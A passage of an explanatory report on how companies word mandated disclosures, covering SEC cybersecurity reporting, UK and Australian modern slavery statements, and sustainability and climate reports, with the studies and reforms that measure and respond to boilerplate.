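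Companies were also careful with claims that someone could check. Of the 97 companies, 51 said that their programmes were "informed by" or "aligned" with the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government standards body. Handler and colleagues advise caution with such statements because the SEC had charged the software company SolarWinds with misleading investors by stating that it followed the framework, when internal assessments showed that it did not meet most of the controls.

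Some companies volunteered facts that the SEC had decided not to require. For example, 14% reported having directors with information-security experience. Handler and colleagues think this may be because Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, scores companies on the subject. If so, an outside score led companies to disclose more than the law required.

SEC staff rarely pressed companies for more detail in the first year. By the end of November 2024 they had sent five letters about Item 1C, two of which only asked for a section that the company had left out.

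### What explains the differences between companies

Haapamäki and Sihvonen measured the length, redundancy and specificity of the 3,440 sections. The sections averaged 739 words. To measure redundancy, which they call bloat, they had a language model summarise each section and calculated how much shorter the summary was. Bloat averaged 0.59, so a typical summary was about two-fifths as long as the original. Specificity, calculated using Hope and colleagues' measure, averaged 0.05.

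Their statistical models explained only 16% to 18% of the variation in each measure. Company size mattered more than industry. Companies worth more than $10 billion wrote about 900 words on average, while those worth less than $10 million wrote about 500. The larger companies' disclosures were also more specific and more redundant. The length and specificity of a company's disclosure followed those of its close competitors, as one would expect if companies copy each other.

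A past cyberattack was not significantly related to any of the three measures. Earlier studies of voluntary disclosure had found that breached companies wrote more. Haapamäki and Sihvonen suggest that the rule set a minimum that brought the other companies up to a similar level. A less favourable reading is that a company's own experience hardly affects how it describes its defences.

Companies whose annual reports contained more legal language wrote shorter and less specific Item 1C sections. Haapamäki and Sihvonen interpret this as a defence against lawsuits, although the share of legal words in a report is only a rough measure of the risk of being sued.

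The specificity score counts proper names and abbreviations, so "NIST" raises a company's score even though more than half of the largest companies mention it. A section could score well by listing standard frameworks and job titles and still fit most competitors. The four industry experts Haapamäki and Sihvonen interviewed found the cybersecurity sections more useful for compliance than for understanding a company's operations. They thought the main benefit was internal, because the rule made companies document who was responsible for what.

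### Whether investors noticed

Haapamäki and Sihvonen also tested whether the wording of Item 1C affected share prices and trading volumes over the three days around a filing. They excluded filings that coincided with earnings announcements, which left 1,204 companies. Length, redundancy and specificity were not significantly related to prices or volumes.

The test was too imprecise to show that the section was worthless to investors. The published coefficients imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in specificity was associated with a price movement about 0.04 percentage points smaller, give or take roughly 0.3 points. The test could not have detected an effect as small as the 0.08 points that Hope and colleagues found for the entire risk-factor section.

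After the rule, analysts' discussion of cybersecurity also did not increase significantly more on American companies' earnings calls than on those of foreign companies the rule did not cover. Investors did not download amended filings significantly more often when the amendment added a missing Item 1C, but only 11 amendments added one.

Haapamäki and Sihvonen favor the explanation that the yearly section confirms what investors have already learned from faster sources, but they accept that investors may find it uninformative. The first explanation depends on whether the faster reports contain much information.

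### Reports of actual incidents

AT&T's filings show how much a disclosure's content can depend on what triggers it. In the risk factors of its annual report for 2023, the company warned that cyberattacks "may have a material adverse effect" and listed common types of attack. Under Item 1C, it described the audit committee's duties and the security office. In July 2024 it reported an incident under Item 1.05, stating that intruders had copied files from a workspace on another company's cloud platform between 14 and 25 April, and that the files contained records of customers' calls and texts.

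A company can warn of future attacks in words that would also fit its competitors, but it's much harder to describe a particular theft so generically. Investors also respond more clearly to incidents than to warnings. Haapamäki and Sihvonen cite a review of 45 studies, about three-quarters of which found that reported breaches lowered the company's share price. They also cite a study in which the immediate fall was larger when the company disclosed the breach on Form 8-K.

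The early Item 1.05 reports nevertheless gave little information about the consequences of incidents. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), a law firm's review of the first year, found that only seven of 26 companies identified a material impact in their first report, and two more did so in amendments. The other 17, about two-thirds of the total, used a form meant for material incidents without identifying a material impact.

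Many of these companies were probably being cautious, since the deadline is short and a late report could break the rule. But when companies report minor incidents as a precaution, investors can't tell which ones matter. Cyber risk factors had lost value in much the same way after 2011. On 21 May 2024, according to Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity*, the head of the SEC division that reviews company filings urged companies to keep Item 1.05 for material incidents. They could report other incidents under Item 8.01, which is for voluntary news.

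Companies followed the advice quickly. Debevoise counted 17 companies that reported incidents under Item 1.05 and six under Item 8.01 before the statement. From then until the end of 2024, it counted nine under Item 1.05 and 28 under Item 8.01. The change should make an Item 1.05 report a stronger signal, but most incident reports now go under Item 8.01, which does not require the company to describe the impact.

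A company can also report an incident only under the voluntary heading. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a vendor of filing data, cites Stryker, a medical-device maker that reported an incident under Item 8.01 in March 2026 and said it had not yet determined whether the impact would be material. No Item 1.05 report followed. River Financial, by contrast, filed under Item 1.05 in June 2026 and amended its report three times in five weeks.

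The arrangement depends on companies' own judgements of materiality, and the Tulsa study gives some reason to doubt those judgements. In annual reports from before the rule, 19 of the 61 ransomware victims called their damage immaterial, and only one said outright that an incident was material. Among the 14 that gave figures, the median loss was $17.9 million for those that called it immaterial and $44.5 million for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but with groups of six and eight companies, only a very large difference would have been.

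Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) concluded that companies reported incidents quickly but gave only the bare minimum of detail. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that recent reports gave more detail about the affected systems and data, particularly under Item 1.05. Both can be right, because companies may become better at describing an intrusion while still saying little about its financial cost.

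### The objection that detail helps attackers

Business groups argued that specific disclosure would make companies less safe. They said a report filed during an attack could alert the intruder that the company had noticed it. Other criminals could learn of a weakness and exploit it at the same company or at others that used the same supplier. Some commenters said the SEC's original proposal would give attackers a "road map".

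The SEC accepted part of the argument and dropped proposed requirements to state whether an incident was continuing, whether the company had fixed it and whether intruders had compromised any data. The final rule requires companies to describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material impact. They need not describe their systems or planned response in technical detail that would hamper the response. They may also delay a report if the Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

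But the SEC refused to let companies wait until they had contained an attack. It acknowledged that a report might still tip off an intruder, but judged that investors' need for timely information justified the risk, and noted that some companies already disclosed attacks in progress. A delay could also let employees, attackers and others who knew about an incident trade the shares before the public found out.

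The objection is strongest for network designs, unrepaired weaknesses and the tools a company uses to detect intruders. It's much weaker for the cost of a past attack, the number of people affected or the name of the responsible officer, none of which would help anyone break in. The limit of an insurance policy is a harder case, since an extortionist might use it to set a ransom. Much of what the ransomware victims left out would not have helped an attacker.

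Companies can instead report sensitive details confidentially. A 2022 law provides for companies in critical sectors such as energy to report incidents to the government's cybersecurity agency within 72 hours, and the agency may publish the information only in anonymised form. Confidential reporting helps the authorities respond, but as the SEC pointed out, it does not give investors the public information they need.

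### Pressure to relax the rule

The 2023 rule has come under pressure since the SEC's leadership changed in 2025. In May 2025, groups including the American Bankers Association petitioned the SEC to rescind the incident-reporting requirement. According to RANE's *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules*, they argued that it confused companies and investors and could expose information that ransomware groups would exploit. The SEC also withdrew separate cybersecurity proposals for brokers and investment advisers. Alston & Bird's *SEC Withdraws Proposed Cyber-Related Rule Applicable to Broker-Dealers and Signals SolarWinds Settlement* links the withdrawal to a broader effort to reduce compliance burdens. In November 2025, the SEC dropped its case against SolarWinds.

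In January 2026, SEC Chairman Atkins invited comments on all of Regulation S-K, which contains the risk-factor and Item 1C requirements (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested simplifying Item 1C, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*. But the SEC's November proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), concerns executive pay and does not amend the cybersecurity requirements.

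Goodwin's *Revisiting Regulation S-K* (2026), a law firm's summary of the public comments, reports that some commenters want to eliminate or substantially revise the cybersecurity rule because they think it overemphasises a single risk. Others complain that the general risk-factor requirement encourages long boilerplate, and many blame fear of lawsuits. One of their proposals is a safe harbour for companies that omit generic risks. This would address a real cause of padding and probably shorten the risk-factor section, but it would not give companies a reason to be more specific about the risks they still disclose.

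## Modern slavery statements in the United Kingdom and Australia

Modern slavery means forced labour, debt bondage, human trafficking and similar abuses. It often occurs at a supplier several contracts away from the company whose name is on the product. Several governments have responded with disclosure laws, which require large companies to publish what they are doing about slavery but don't require them to act against it. California passed one in 2010, the UK in 2015 and Australia in 2018.

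The British and Australian laws have nearly the same aim but different designs. The UK let each company decide what to put in its statement, while Australia required statements to cover certain subjects and created a public register of them. Neither law initially included fines for poor statements.

### How the two laws work

Section 54 of the *Modern Slavery Act 2015* covers organisations that do business in the UK and have a turnover of at least £36 million. Each must publish a yearly statement of the steps it has taken to keep slavery out of its business and supply chains, or a statement that it has taken no such steps. The Act lists six subjects that the statement "may include":

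- the organisation's structure and supply chains
- its policies
- its due diligence, meaning the checks it makes on its own business and its suppliers
- where the risks lie and what it has done about them
- its effectiveness, measured against indicators it considers appropriate
- staff training

A company can lawfully publish a statement that covers none of the six topics the UK Act suggests, according to the law firm Travers Smith's commentary *Modern Slavery Act* (2026). But the board must approve the statement, a director must sign it, and the company's homepage must link to it. If a company ignores these duties, the government can ask a court for an injunction, but it has never done so.

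It is unusual for a disclosure law to let companies state that they have done nothing. Economists' models of disclosure depend on readers treating silence as bad news, and a company using this option would admit the bad news explicitly instead of staying silent. But it has little reason to do so when a few general paragraphs about its values also satisfy the law and look better.

Australia's law applies to organisations with annual revenue of more than A$100 million. They must submit a statement covering mandatory criteria to a public register, where anyone can see which statements are missing. The government can ask a company to correct a failure or can publish a notice that the company has not complied, according to Mondaq's *Modern Slavery Act reform*.

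### What British companies disclosed

The most detailed British evidence comes from *Modern Slavery Reporting Practices in the UK* (Young and Gad, 2022). The Financial Reporting Council, which oversees UK corporate reporting, commissioned the study from Lancaster University in collaboration with the government's Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner. It covers the latest modern slavery statements and annual reports available in June 2021 from 100 companies of various sizes listed on the London Stock Exchange.

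Analysts read the documents and rated each company's disclosure on 90 features as absent or immaterial, moderate, or comprehensive. Reading lets analysts recognise empty paragraphs, which they couldn't do by counting names and numbers. Most of the published percentages count only comprehensive disclosure, so a company that gave partial information on a subject is treated as not disclosing it. A second review checked the ratings for consistency, and the results held when the researchers scored ambiguous cases differently.

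The law covered all 100 companies, but 12 had no statement. The analysts found only 36% of the statements clear and easy to read. Some of the longest were mostly boilerplate. Only 46% of the companies gave an informative account of their policies, and only 42% gave one of slavery in relation to their structure and supply chains.

Companies were much readier to describe a procedure than to disclose what it had found:

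| What the company disclosed | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| It assesses slavery risks in its supply chain | 70% |
| The risks it identified there | 40% |
| An action plan based on the risks it identified | 28% |
| The results of corrective action | 12% |

The pattern was similar for performance indicators. About 39% of companies named at least one indicator and explained why they used it, 25% gave results, and 12% confirmed that they had based decisions on them. While 61% reported having slavery clauses in their supplier contracts, only 18% reported engaging directly with workers in the supply chain, for example through interviews or site visits, and 15% disclosed that they worked with suppliers to improve labour practices.

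A company can say it assesses risk in words that would fit any competitor, but a list of the risks it found is harder to copy and could embarrass it. Young and Gad suggest that fear of damage to their reputations may partly explain why companies say so little about results. Other companies may have had no results to report because they had never measured anything or had a procedure only on paper, which is worse for workers than withholding results.

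Some indicators can contribute to modern slavery. A target for faster production, for example, may push a supplier towards forced labour to meet the deadline. Only 3% of companies disclosed that they had reviewed their targets for this effect. Such a review would require a company to examine its own buying practices, which is more uncomfortable than asking suppliers to sign a code of conduct.

The annual reports give another reason to doubt how seriously boards took the subject. Large British companies must explain each year how their directors have considered employees, suppliers and others affected by the business. Only 13% of the companies mentioned forced labour or slavery in that explanation, and only one included indicators on it. 14% of annual reports linked directly to the slavery statement. Directors had signed 92% of the statements, so a director's signature seems weak evidence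 that the board treated slavery as a business risk.

FTSE 100 companies, the largest, disclosed the most. But small listed companies did about as well as medium-sized ones on policies and training, and better on describing their structure. Companies in sectors that depend heavily on manual labour, such as basic materials and consumer staples, generally gave more detail than technology and financial companies. The sector difference is mildly encouraging because it suggests that disclosure responds to actual risk. It may also reflect more persistent questions from investors and campaigners.

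Young and Gad also found some improvement since 2018, when the non-profit Business and Human Rights Resource Centre assessed FTSE 100 companies using an earlier version of the same template. The 2021 sample scored higher in most areas even though it included many smaller companies, which usually disclose less. Disclosure therefore improved under the discretionary regime, but after six years companies mostly described their procedures.

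A voluntary government register, launched in March 2021, did little at first to make the statements easier to compare. A year later, 72% of the companies had linked a statement to it, but only 14% of those links led to a statement for 2021. Most led to one for 2020.

### What Australian companies disclosed

The Australian law made compulsory the subjects that British companies could choose whether to cover, but many companies did not cover them. Dinshaw, Nolan and colleagues (2022), in *Two years of corporate reporting under Australia's Modern Slavery Act*, followed companies that bought from high-risk sources of clothing (China), rubber gloves (Malaysia), fruit and vegetables (Australia) and seafood (Thailand). They had assessed 102 companies' first statements and then looked for the same companies' second ones.

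The researchers found second statements on the register for 92 companies. Of the ten companies without one, up to seven had probably failed to submit a statement that the law required, including three that confirmed it. The researchers scored those three as zero, so the results cover 95 companies.

In the second year, 66% of the 95 companies left out at least one of the mandatory criteria, compared with 77% in the first. The average score rose from 37% to 44%. Nestlé and the supermarket chain Coles scored 89%, while the lowest-scoring company that submitted a statement got 12%. Some companies largely reprinted their first statement.

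Some companies omitted risks that were already public knowledge. Campaigners and journalists had reported on the forced labour of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, and the researchers had raised it in their first report, but 72% of the companies that bought clothing from China did not mention it. Half of the healthcare companies that bought Malaysian gloves did not identify the industry as high-risk. The American companies that rarely warned of ransomware before an attack had a better excuse, because ransomware was a newer threat.

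Most of the improvement between the two years was in policies, codes of conduct and training. The share of companies stating a commitment to a living wage in their supply chains rose from 14% to 21%, but the share reporting human rights checks on new suppliers rose only from 25% to 26%. Some factual disclosures did become more common, with the share naming the countries of their suppliers rising from 25% to 31% and the share disclosing allegations or cases of slavery and their response rising from 8% to 14%. The increase in reported allegations and cases is one of the better signs in the study, because a company that reports a case may look worse than one that reports none.

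Dinshaw and colleagues also compared companies' second statements with the promises in their first, and found that the companies had not fulfilled 56% of their commitments to improve. This is a more demanding test than scoring a single document, because a promise to train buyers or map suppliers can sound specific and still go unfulfilled, and readers can't check until the following year.

The test is itself limited because the researchers relied on published statements without verifying what companies had done. A company that kept a promise but didn't report it would appear to have broken it, and a company that falsely claimed success would appear reliable. One year may also be too short to fulfil a large commitment. The 56% is best read as the share of promises for which companies could not or did not show results.

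The researchers chose companies with known high-risk suppliers, so the results do not describe Australian business as a whole. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign for stronger laws, and they wanted Australia to require companies to prevent slavery, not only report on it. That doesn't make their counts wrong, but it could have made them stricter when judging what counts as "effective action", which they found at 33% of companies.

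### Did compulsory subjects make a difference?

The two studies asked some similar questions, so a rough comparison is possible.

| Subject | UK: 100 listed companies | Australia: 95 high-risk buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on new suppliers | 54% assess slavery risks before signing contracts | 26% carry out human rights due diligence |
| Risks in the supply chain | 40% disclosed them sufficiently | 57% identified the obvious ones |
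| Work with outside groups | 39% take part in joint initiatives | 35% work with unions, migrant groups or civil society |
| Effectiveness | 25% gave results against indicators | 19% reflected on the past year's effectiveness |

Australian companies did better on identifying risks, British companies did better on checking suppliers, and the scores in the other two rows are close. If requiring companies to cover certain subjects had greatly changed the statements, Australian companies would probably have a more consistent lead.

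But the table can't show that the mandatory criteria had no effect. The British companies were all listed and so faced investor scrutiny, whereas the Australian companies were chosen for their suppliers. Young and Gad counted only comprehensive disclosure, while the Australian researchers sometimes asked only whether a company had mentioned a particular risk. The Australian statements also came from the second year of a new law, while the British ones came from about the sixth year of the UK's law. Any of these differences could hide a moderate benefit from the criteria or create the appearance of one.

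The Australian compliance rate is more informative because it measures the statements against the law. Two years after reporting began, two-thirds of the companies had not covered everything the law required. Many companies evidently leave out mandatory subjects when the only likely consequence is a poor score from researchers.

Both samples also had missing statements. In the UK, 12 of 100 companies had none. In Australia, 10 of 102 companies had no second statement on the register, and up to seven of those 10 had probably broken the law. A register makes a missing statement easier to notice, but someone still has to act on it.

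International accounting standards worked better, and boilerplate fell when they became compulsory. They required specific facts under detailed rules, and auditors checked the accounts. The Australian slavery law listed topics for companies to cover but did not prescribe comparable measures or require auditors to check the statements. A company asked to describe its due diligence can write almost anything. It would have less freedom if it had to state how many suppliers it had inspected, in which countries, and how many workers had recovered illegal recruitment fees.

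### The British bill of 2026

The British government introduced the Immigration and Asylum Bill on 30 June 2026. Most of the bill concerns migration, but it would also replace the optional list in section 54 with compulsory content. Quinn Emanuel's *Amendments to the Modern Slavery Act 2015* (2026), a law firm's summary of the bill as introduced, describes six mandatory areas:

- structure, operations and supply chains
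- risks and the steps taken to assess and reduce them
- policies
- due diligence
- training, including for workers in the supply chain
- the effectiveness of the company's actions

Under the bill, a company could still report that it had no policy or had taken no steps in an area, but it would have to give reasons, an approach lawyers call "comply or explain". Readers could then see what a company had omitted in each area. At present, a company can write four pages about its policies without saying whether it has ever assessed a supplier. Under the bill, a company that had never done so would have to admit it, and a director would have to sign the admission. Travers Smith expects boards to ask managers questions that the current law does not prompt.

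The explanations could also become boilerplate. An office-based company might write that it considers its risk low because it employs mostly professionals, and thousands of others could copy the sentence. Travers Smith notes that even these companies use agency and subcontracted staff, who may be more vulnerable. A good explanation would therefore have to discuss workers such as the company's cleaners and caterers, but the bill lets the company decide how much to say about them.

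The person signing would also have to declare that the statement was accurate to the best of their knowledge and belief. This should discourage false claims, which specificity scores cannot detect, but it does less to discourage vague ones. A signatory can easily declare that "we take a risk-based approach to our suppliers", but would need someone to check the records before declaring that "we inspected 140 factories". The wording also protects a director who does not know the facts, so a company that never investigates its suppliers has little to fear from the declaration.

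As introduced, the bill allows a financial penalty of up to £1 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher. The £1 million limit, which applies to companies with a turnover of up to £100 million, would be nearly 3% of turnover for a company at the £36 million threshold. A company with a turnover of £2 billion could face a penalty of £20 million. The government could impose only one penalty per statement per year, and a company with a reasonable excuse would not be penalised.

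Whether this would reduce boilerplate depends on what triggers a penalty. In the simple model of disclosure costs, specific facts cost a company c, generic text is free, and companies scoring below a threshold t choose generic text. If a company that publishes generic text can also expect a penalty p, the threshold company is indifferent when:

t − c = t ÷ 2 − p, so t = 2(c − p)

With a cost of 0.1 and no penalty, the lowest fifth of companies write boilerplate. An expected penalty of 0.05 reduces that group to the lowest tenth, and one of 0.1 eliminates it. The expected penalty is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of receiving it, so even a large maximum fine has little effect if officials rarely impose it. If officials fine only companies that publish nothing or omit a heading, the expected penalty remains zero for a company that fills all six headings with generic text.

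Travers Smith points out that the bill's penalties would apply to a failure to comply with any of the reporting duties, which could include deficient content as well as a late or missing statement. But later regulations would set out how officials assess a breach and determine the amount of the penalty. Judging whether an account of due diligence is adequate takes far more work than noticing a missed deadline.

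For similar reasons, BIICL's *Strengthening Transparency in Supply Chains in the Immigration and Asylum Bill* (2026), a briefing from a British legal research institute, predicts that more organisations would publish statements but that the quality would not improve significantly. The Australian results support the prediction about quality, but Australia's criteria did not come with fines, so that part of the British design is untested.

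The bill makes some other changes that are easier to enforce. Organisations would have to publish within six months of the end of their financial year, where the current law sets no deadline. Public authorities with budgets above a certain size would also have to report, and would probably ask their contractors for information to include in their statements. Contractors may find it harder to rely on generic text when answering a customer's detailed questionnaire than when writing a statement for their website.

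The House of Commons passed the Immigration and Asylum Bill by 290 votes to 94 on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commons Passes Bill Extending Standard Migrant Settlement Wait to 10 Years* (2026). It was not yet law on 19 November, when UK Parliament's bill page, *Immigration and Asylum Bill* (2026), listed it in the House of Lords. The version sent to the Lords still has clauses on the content, approval, publication and enforcement of slavery statements, as the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) show. If the bill passes, the government would still have to decide when the new reporting duties take effect.

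### From reporting to prevention

Many critics of both laws think better statements are not enough. In 2024, a House of Lords committee recommended that large companies be required to carry out human rights due diligence, and asked the government to consider banning imports made with forced labour. According to Quinn Emanuel, the bill as introduced contains neither measure. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Policy Brief* (2026) welcomes the stronger transparency duty but warns that the UK is becoming a dumping ground for goods made with forced labour.

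On 16 July 2026 the Australian government announced plans for a criminal offence of failing to prevent modern slavery, along with civil penalties for companies that break the existing reporting law. The Attorney-General's Department's *Strengthening Australia's legislative response to modern slavery in supply chains* (2026) sets out how the offence might work. It would apply to corporations with annual revenue of more than A$100 million. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that slavery, servitude, forced labour or debt bondage had occurred, and connect it with the goods or services the corporation bought. They would not need a conviction of the person directly responsible.

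The corporation could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable steps to prevent the abuse. The government would publish guidance on such steps, and evidence that the corporation had followed it could support the defence. One option for the maximum fine is three times the benefit the corporation gained or, if no one can calculate the benefit, 10% of its annual turnover.

Such an offence could affect disclosure even though it is not a disclosure rule. A company that may one day have to prove it took reasonable steps has a reason to keep dated, detailed records of inspections and of what it did about the results. Those records would make a specific statement easier to write. The company would also find it harder to remain uninformed about its suppliers, because ignorance would be a poor basis for the defence.

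But the same offence could make companies more guarded in public. A statement that names a dangerous supplier might help prosecutors show that the company knew of the risk. This matters most if the government chooses recklessness as the standard, since prosecutors would then have to prove that the company was aware of a substantial risk. Under strict or absolute liability, which the department also listed as options, they would not need to prove knowledge, so a company would have less to lose by publishing what it knew.

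Australian businesses and other interested groups disagree about how far enforcement of the reporting law should go. The government consulted 630 of them between July 2025 and April 2026. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Modern Slavery Act consultations* (2026), they broadly supported powers to deal with objective failures such as a missing statement. Views on penalties were mixed, and participants generally wanted a proportionate response to less objective failures such as inadequate reporting. The British regulations will face the same difficulty, because the breaches that are easiest to punish fairly have the least to do with a statement's content.

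The United States has added some urgency by threatening tariffs on countries that it thinks do too little to keep out goods made with forced labour. Walk Free (2026), an anti-slavery organisation, reported that Australia's reform might reduce a proposed American tariff on Australian exports from 12.5% to 10%. The consultation on the new offence closed on 25 September 2026. The proposals published for it were not yet law and did not have final government approval.

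## Sustainability and climate reports

The British and Australian slavery laws listed subjects for companies to cover but prescribed no measures for comparing one company with another. Private organisations have been developing such measures since the late 1990s for sustainability reports, which describe a company's environmental and social record. Companies first adopted the measures voluntarily, and governments later wrote some of them into law. Researchers can therefore compare voluntary frameworks, compulsory reporting and outside checks within one kind of document.

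Most of the evidence is about what companies wrote. A smaller part is about their conduct, which researchers usually measure by greenhouse gas emissions. A reform can improve either reporting or conduct without changing the other.

### The voluntary frameworks

Four frameworks come up repeatedly in the research:

- The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) asks about a company's effects on people and the environment as well as the risks to its finances.
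- The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), founded as an American non-profit, wrote a separate standard for each industry. According to the IFRS Foundation's *Understanding the SASB® Standards*, each one has six topics on average, with set metrics.
- The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) published recommendations in 2017 for describing climate risk under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets.
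- CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, sends companies a questionnaire. Hang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Chitchat with AI*, describe the answers as the world's largest long-running set of climate survey responses.

Sustainability reporting spread quickly without a legal requirement. Rouen, Yoon and Sachdeva, in *The Evolution of ESG Reports and the Role of Voluntary Standards*, found that the share of S&P 500 companies publishing a separate sustainability report rose from 35% to 86% over roughly the 2010s. Many companies followed several frameworks at once. Kim, in *What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose*, found that more than 80% of the American reports that followed GRI in 2022 also followed SASB. Companies rarely dropped a framework after adopting it, which might suggest that they were accumulating frameworks as credentials.

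### From frameworks to law

The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) was formed in 2021 to create a global baseline for these reports, and published its first two standards in 2023 (Brookings, *Assurance and Its Contribution to Sustainable Development*, 2024). The standards build on SASB's industry topics and the TCFD's four headings. The ISSB can't make them compulsory, so each government decides whether to do so. The UK had already required large companies to report along TCFD lines from April 2022.

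A 2014 EU directive required banks, insurers, listed companies and similar organisations with more than 500 employees to report on subjects such as the environment, human rights and corruption, starting with the 2017 financial year. Companies could use any established framework, and the directive left national governments to decide how to enforce it. In 2022 the EU adopted the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), which replaced the choice of framework with detailed standards and made assurance compulsory. The first companies reported under it for the 2024 financial year.

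The EU then cut the new regime back before most companies had reported under it. In 2025 it postponed the start by two years for companies that had not yet begun reporting. In 2026 it limited the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and annual turnover above €450 million, which excludes most of the about 50,000 companies the European Commission had originally expected to report. The EU also dropped plans for compulsory industry-specific standards and a later move to a stricter level of assurance.

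### SASB's review of company filings

While its standards were still provisional, SASB reviewed how American securities filings already covered the topics in those standards. It published the results in December 2016 (*New Report is First to Benchmark Sustainability Disclosures in SEC Filings*, 2016), and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Sustainability Disclosure* (Rodriguez, Cotran and Stewart, 2017) described them in a finance journal. According to the magazine CFO, the review covered 713 annual filings, mostly for 2015, by the top companies in 79 industries. For each topic, the reviewers classed a company's disclosure as absent, boilerplate, tailored narrative or metrics.

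Companies disclosed something in 81% of cases. Of those disclosures, 53% were boilerplate, just under 24% contained metrics, and the rest described the company's own circumstances in words. As a share of all cases, including those with no disclosure, about 43% were boilerplate and 19% had metrics.

SASB used "boilerplate" to mean a little more than text that would fit any company. Its example was "We believe our energy consumption is the lowest in the industry". That claim can be true of only one company in each industry, but its fault is that it gives no figure a reader could check.

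Disclosure quality varied by subject. Accounting Today's *Companies struggle to go beyond boilerplate in sustainability disclosures* reports that topics such as data security and product safety were the most likely to appear in filings but also the most likely to be covered with boilerplate (59%). Only 17% of disclosures on those topics included metrics, compared with 37% of those on the workforce. Robert Herz, a SASB board member, attributed the better workforce disclosures partly to past controversies over conditions in overseas factories.

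Even the companies that gave figures were hard to compare. In the cruise industry, which SASB ranked among the five best for disclosure, Royal Caribbean reported a 21.4% improvement in energy efficiency between 2005 and 2014, while Carnival reported a 20% cut in emissions over the same period. A reader can't tell which company did better, because one measured efficiency and the other measured emissions.

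SASB was promoting its own standards, so it had a reason to find existing disclosures inadequate, but its explanation of why companies wrote this way is plausible. Its founder, Jean Rogers, told Financial Advisor that companies using boilerplate were meeting the letter of securities law without meeting investors' needs. The simple model of disclosure costs predicts this behavior when generic text is free and satisfies the rule.

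### What 15,000 documents contained

SASB's review covered a single point in time, before most companies had adopted a framework. Kim, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Sustainability Disclosures Disclose?*, also covered the period of rapid adoption. They used language models to read more than 15,000 documents that over 2,100 American companies issued between 1998 and 2023, and measured how specific and quantitative the sentences were, how many contained negative news, and how many were "fluff". Trellis' *More fluff in sustainability reports, study finds* gives "Our aim is to be a leader in the industry" as an example of fluff.

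*What do sustainability disclosures disclose?*, a research summary by Altiorem, reports that about 27% of the text in these disclosures was fluff, while quantitative sentences made up 13% and negative sentences 7%. As reporting spread, the average document became less specific, less quantitative and fluffier, although it also had more tables and figures. This was partly because newcomers published thin reports, but specificity and quantitative content also fell among companies that had been reporting since 2015 or earlier.

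These declines are in averages and shares, so companies did not necessarily disclose fewer facts in total. Maximilian Müller, an accounting researcher at the University of Cologne, told Trellis that a company publishing more data also needs more text to explain its methods and assumptions. He thinks the hard information is still there but may be more difficult to find. Between 2006 and 2011, general prose in American risk-factor sections similarly grew faster than names and figures.

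Companies' reports became only slightly more concrete with practice. Companies with a longer record of reporting wrote more concrete reports, but mostly because those that started early were different from the rest. Most of the improvement disappeared in comparisons of each company with its own earlier reports. According to Altiorem, quantitative sentences rose by about 4% and fluff fell by 7% during a company's first three years of reporting.

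To test the frameworks, the researchers compared companies that adopted one with companies that had not yet done so. Three frameworks had the clearest results, and they were mixed:

| Framework | More informative | Less informative |
|---|---|---|
| GRI | More data tables | Lower share of quantitative content in the prose |
| SASB | Less fluff | Lower share of quantitative content in the prose |
| TCFD | Less fluff, more negative news | No clear change |

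The GRI results may partly reflect how the researchers measured quantitative content. If a company moves its emissions figures from paragraphs into a table, readers can compare them more easily, but the prose becomes less quantitative. The same could apply to SASB, which Altiorem also links to more tables, though the increase was smaller. The results don't show that these frameworks make reports worse, but the frameworks did not reliably improve the prose either. Kim also cautions that companies that chose a framework may have reported differently from others even without it.

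Kim argues that outside pressure works best on things that are easy to see. Anyone can tell whether a company has published a report or named a framework, so silence became embarrassing and companies quickly started reporting. People agree much less about what a good paragraph on water use or labour relations should contain, so it's harder to criticise a bad one. In the terms of the economic models, unravelling led companies to publish reports but did not extend to what the reports said.

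### Cheap talk about climate

The most developed measure of vague climate promises comes from ClimateBERT, a language model that researchers trained on news, research abstracts and company reports about climate change. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, used a version of it to find sentences in which companies described climate commitments or actions, and then to sort them into specific and non-specific ones. Their Cheap Talk Index is a simple share:

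index = non-specific commitments ÷ all commitments

Suppose a report contains ten such sentences, four like "We will cut emissions at our plants by 30% between 2020 and 2030" and six like "We are committed to a low-carbon future". The report's index would be 0.6.

Bingler and colleagues applied it to 14,584 annual reports for 2010 to 2020 by large listed companies in the MSCI World index. According to their summary, commitments in climate-related text grew by nearly 20% over the decade, but non-specific commitments grew by almost 80% relative to specific ones.

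They then tested three initiatives. A company can publicly support the TCFD's recommendations, which takes little effort. It can have the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) check its emissions targets. Or it can be one of the large emitters that Climate Action 100+, a group of investors, presses to act.

Investor pressure had the most favourable result. Bingler and colleagues report in slides on their research that the index was about 0.06 lower for companies targeted by Climate Action 100+, or 0.04 lower after controlling for their finances. It was 0.03 to 0.08 higher for TCFD supporters, depending on the test, but this result was weaker from 2017 onwards. SBTi approval made no reliable difference. The tests controlled for country and for trends in each industry, but investors chose their targets because of their emissions, and such companies may face other pressure to be precise. Still,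 it is plausible that follow-up questions from investors lead to more specific disclosure than a public pledge of support does.

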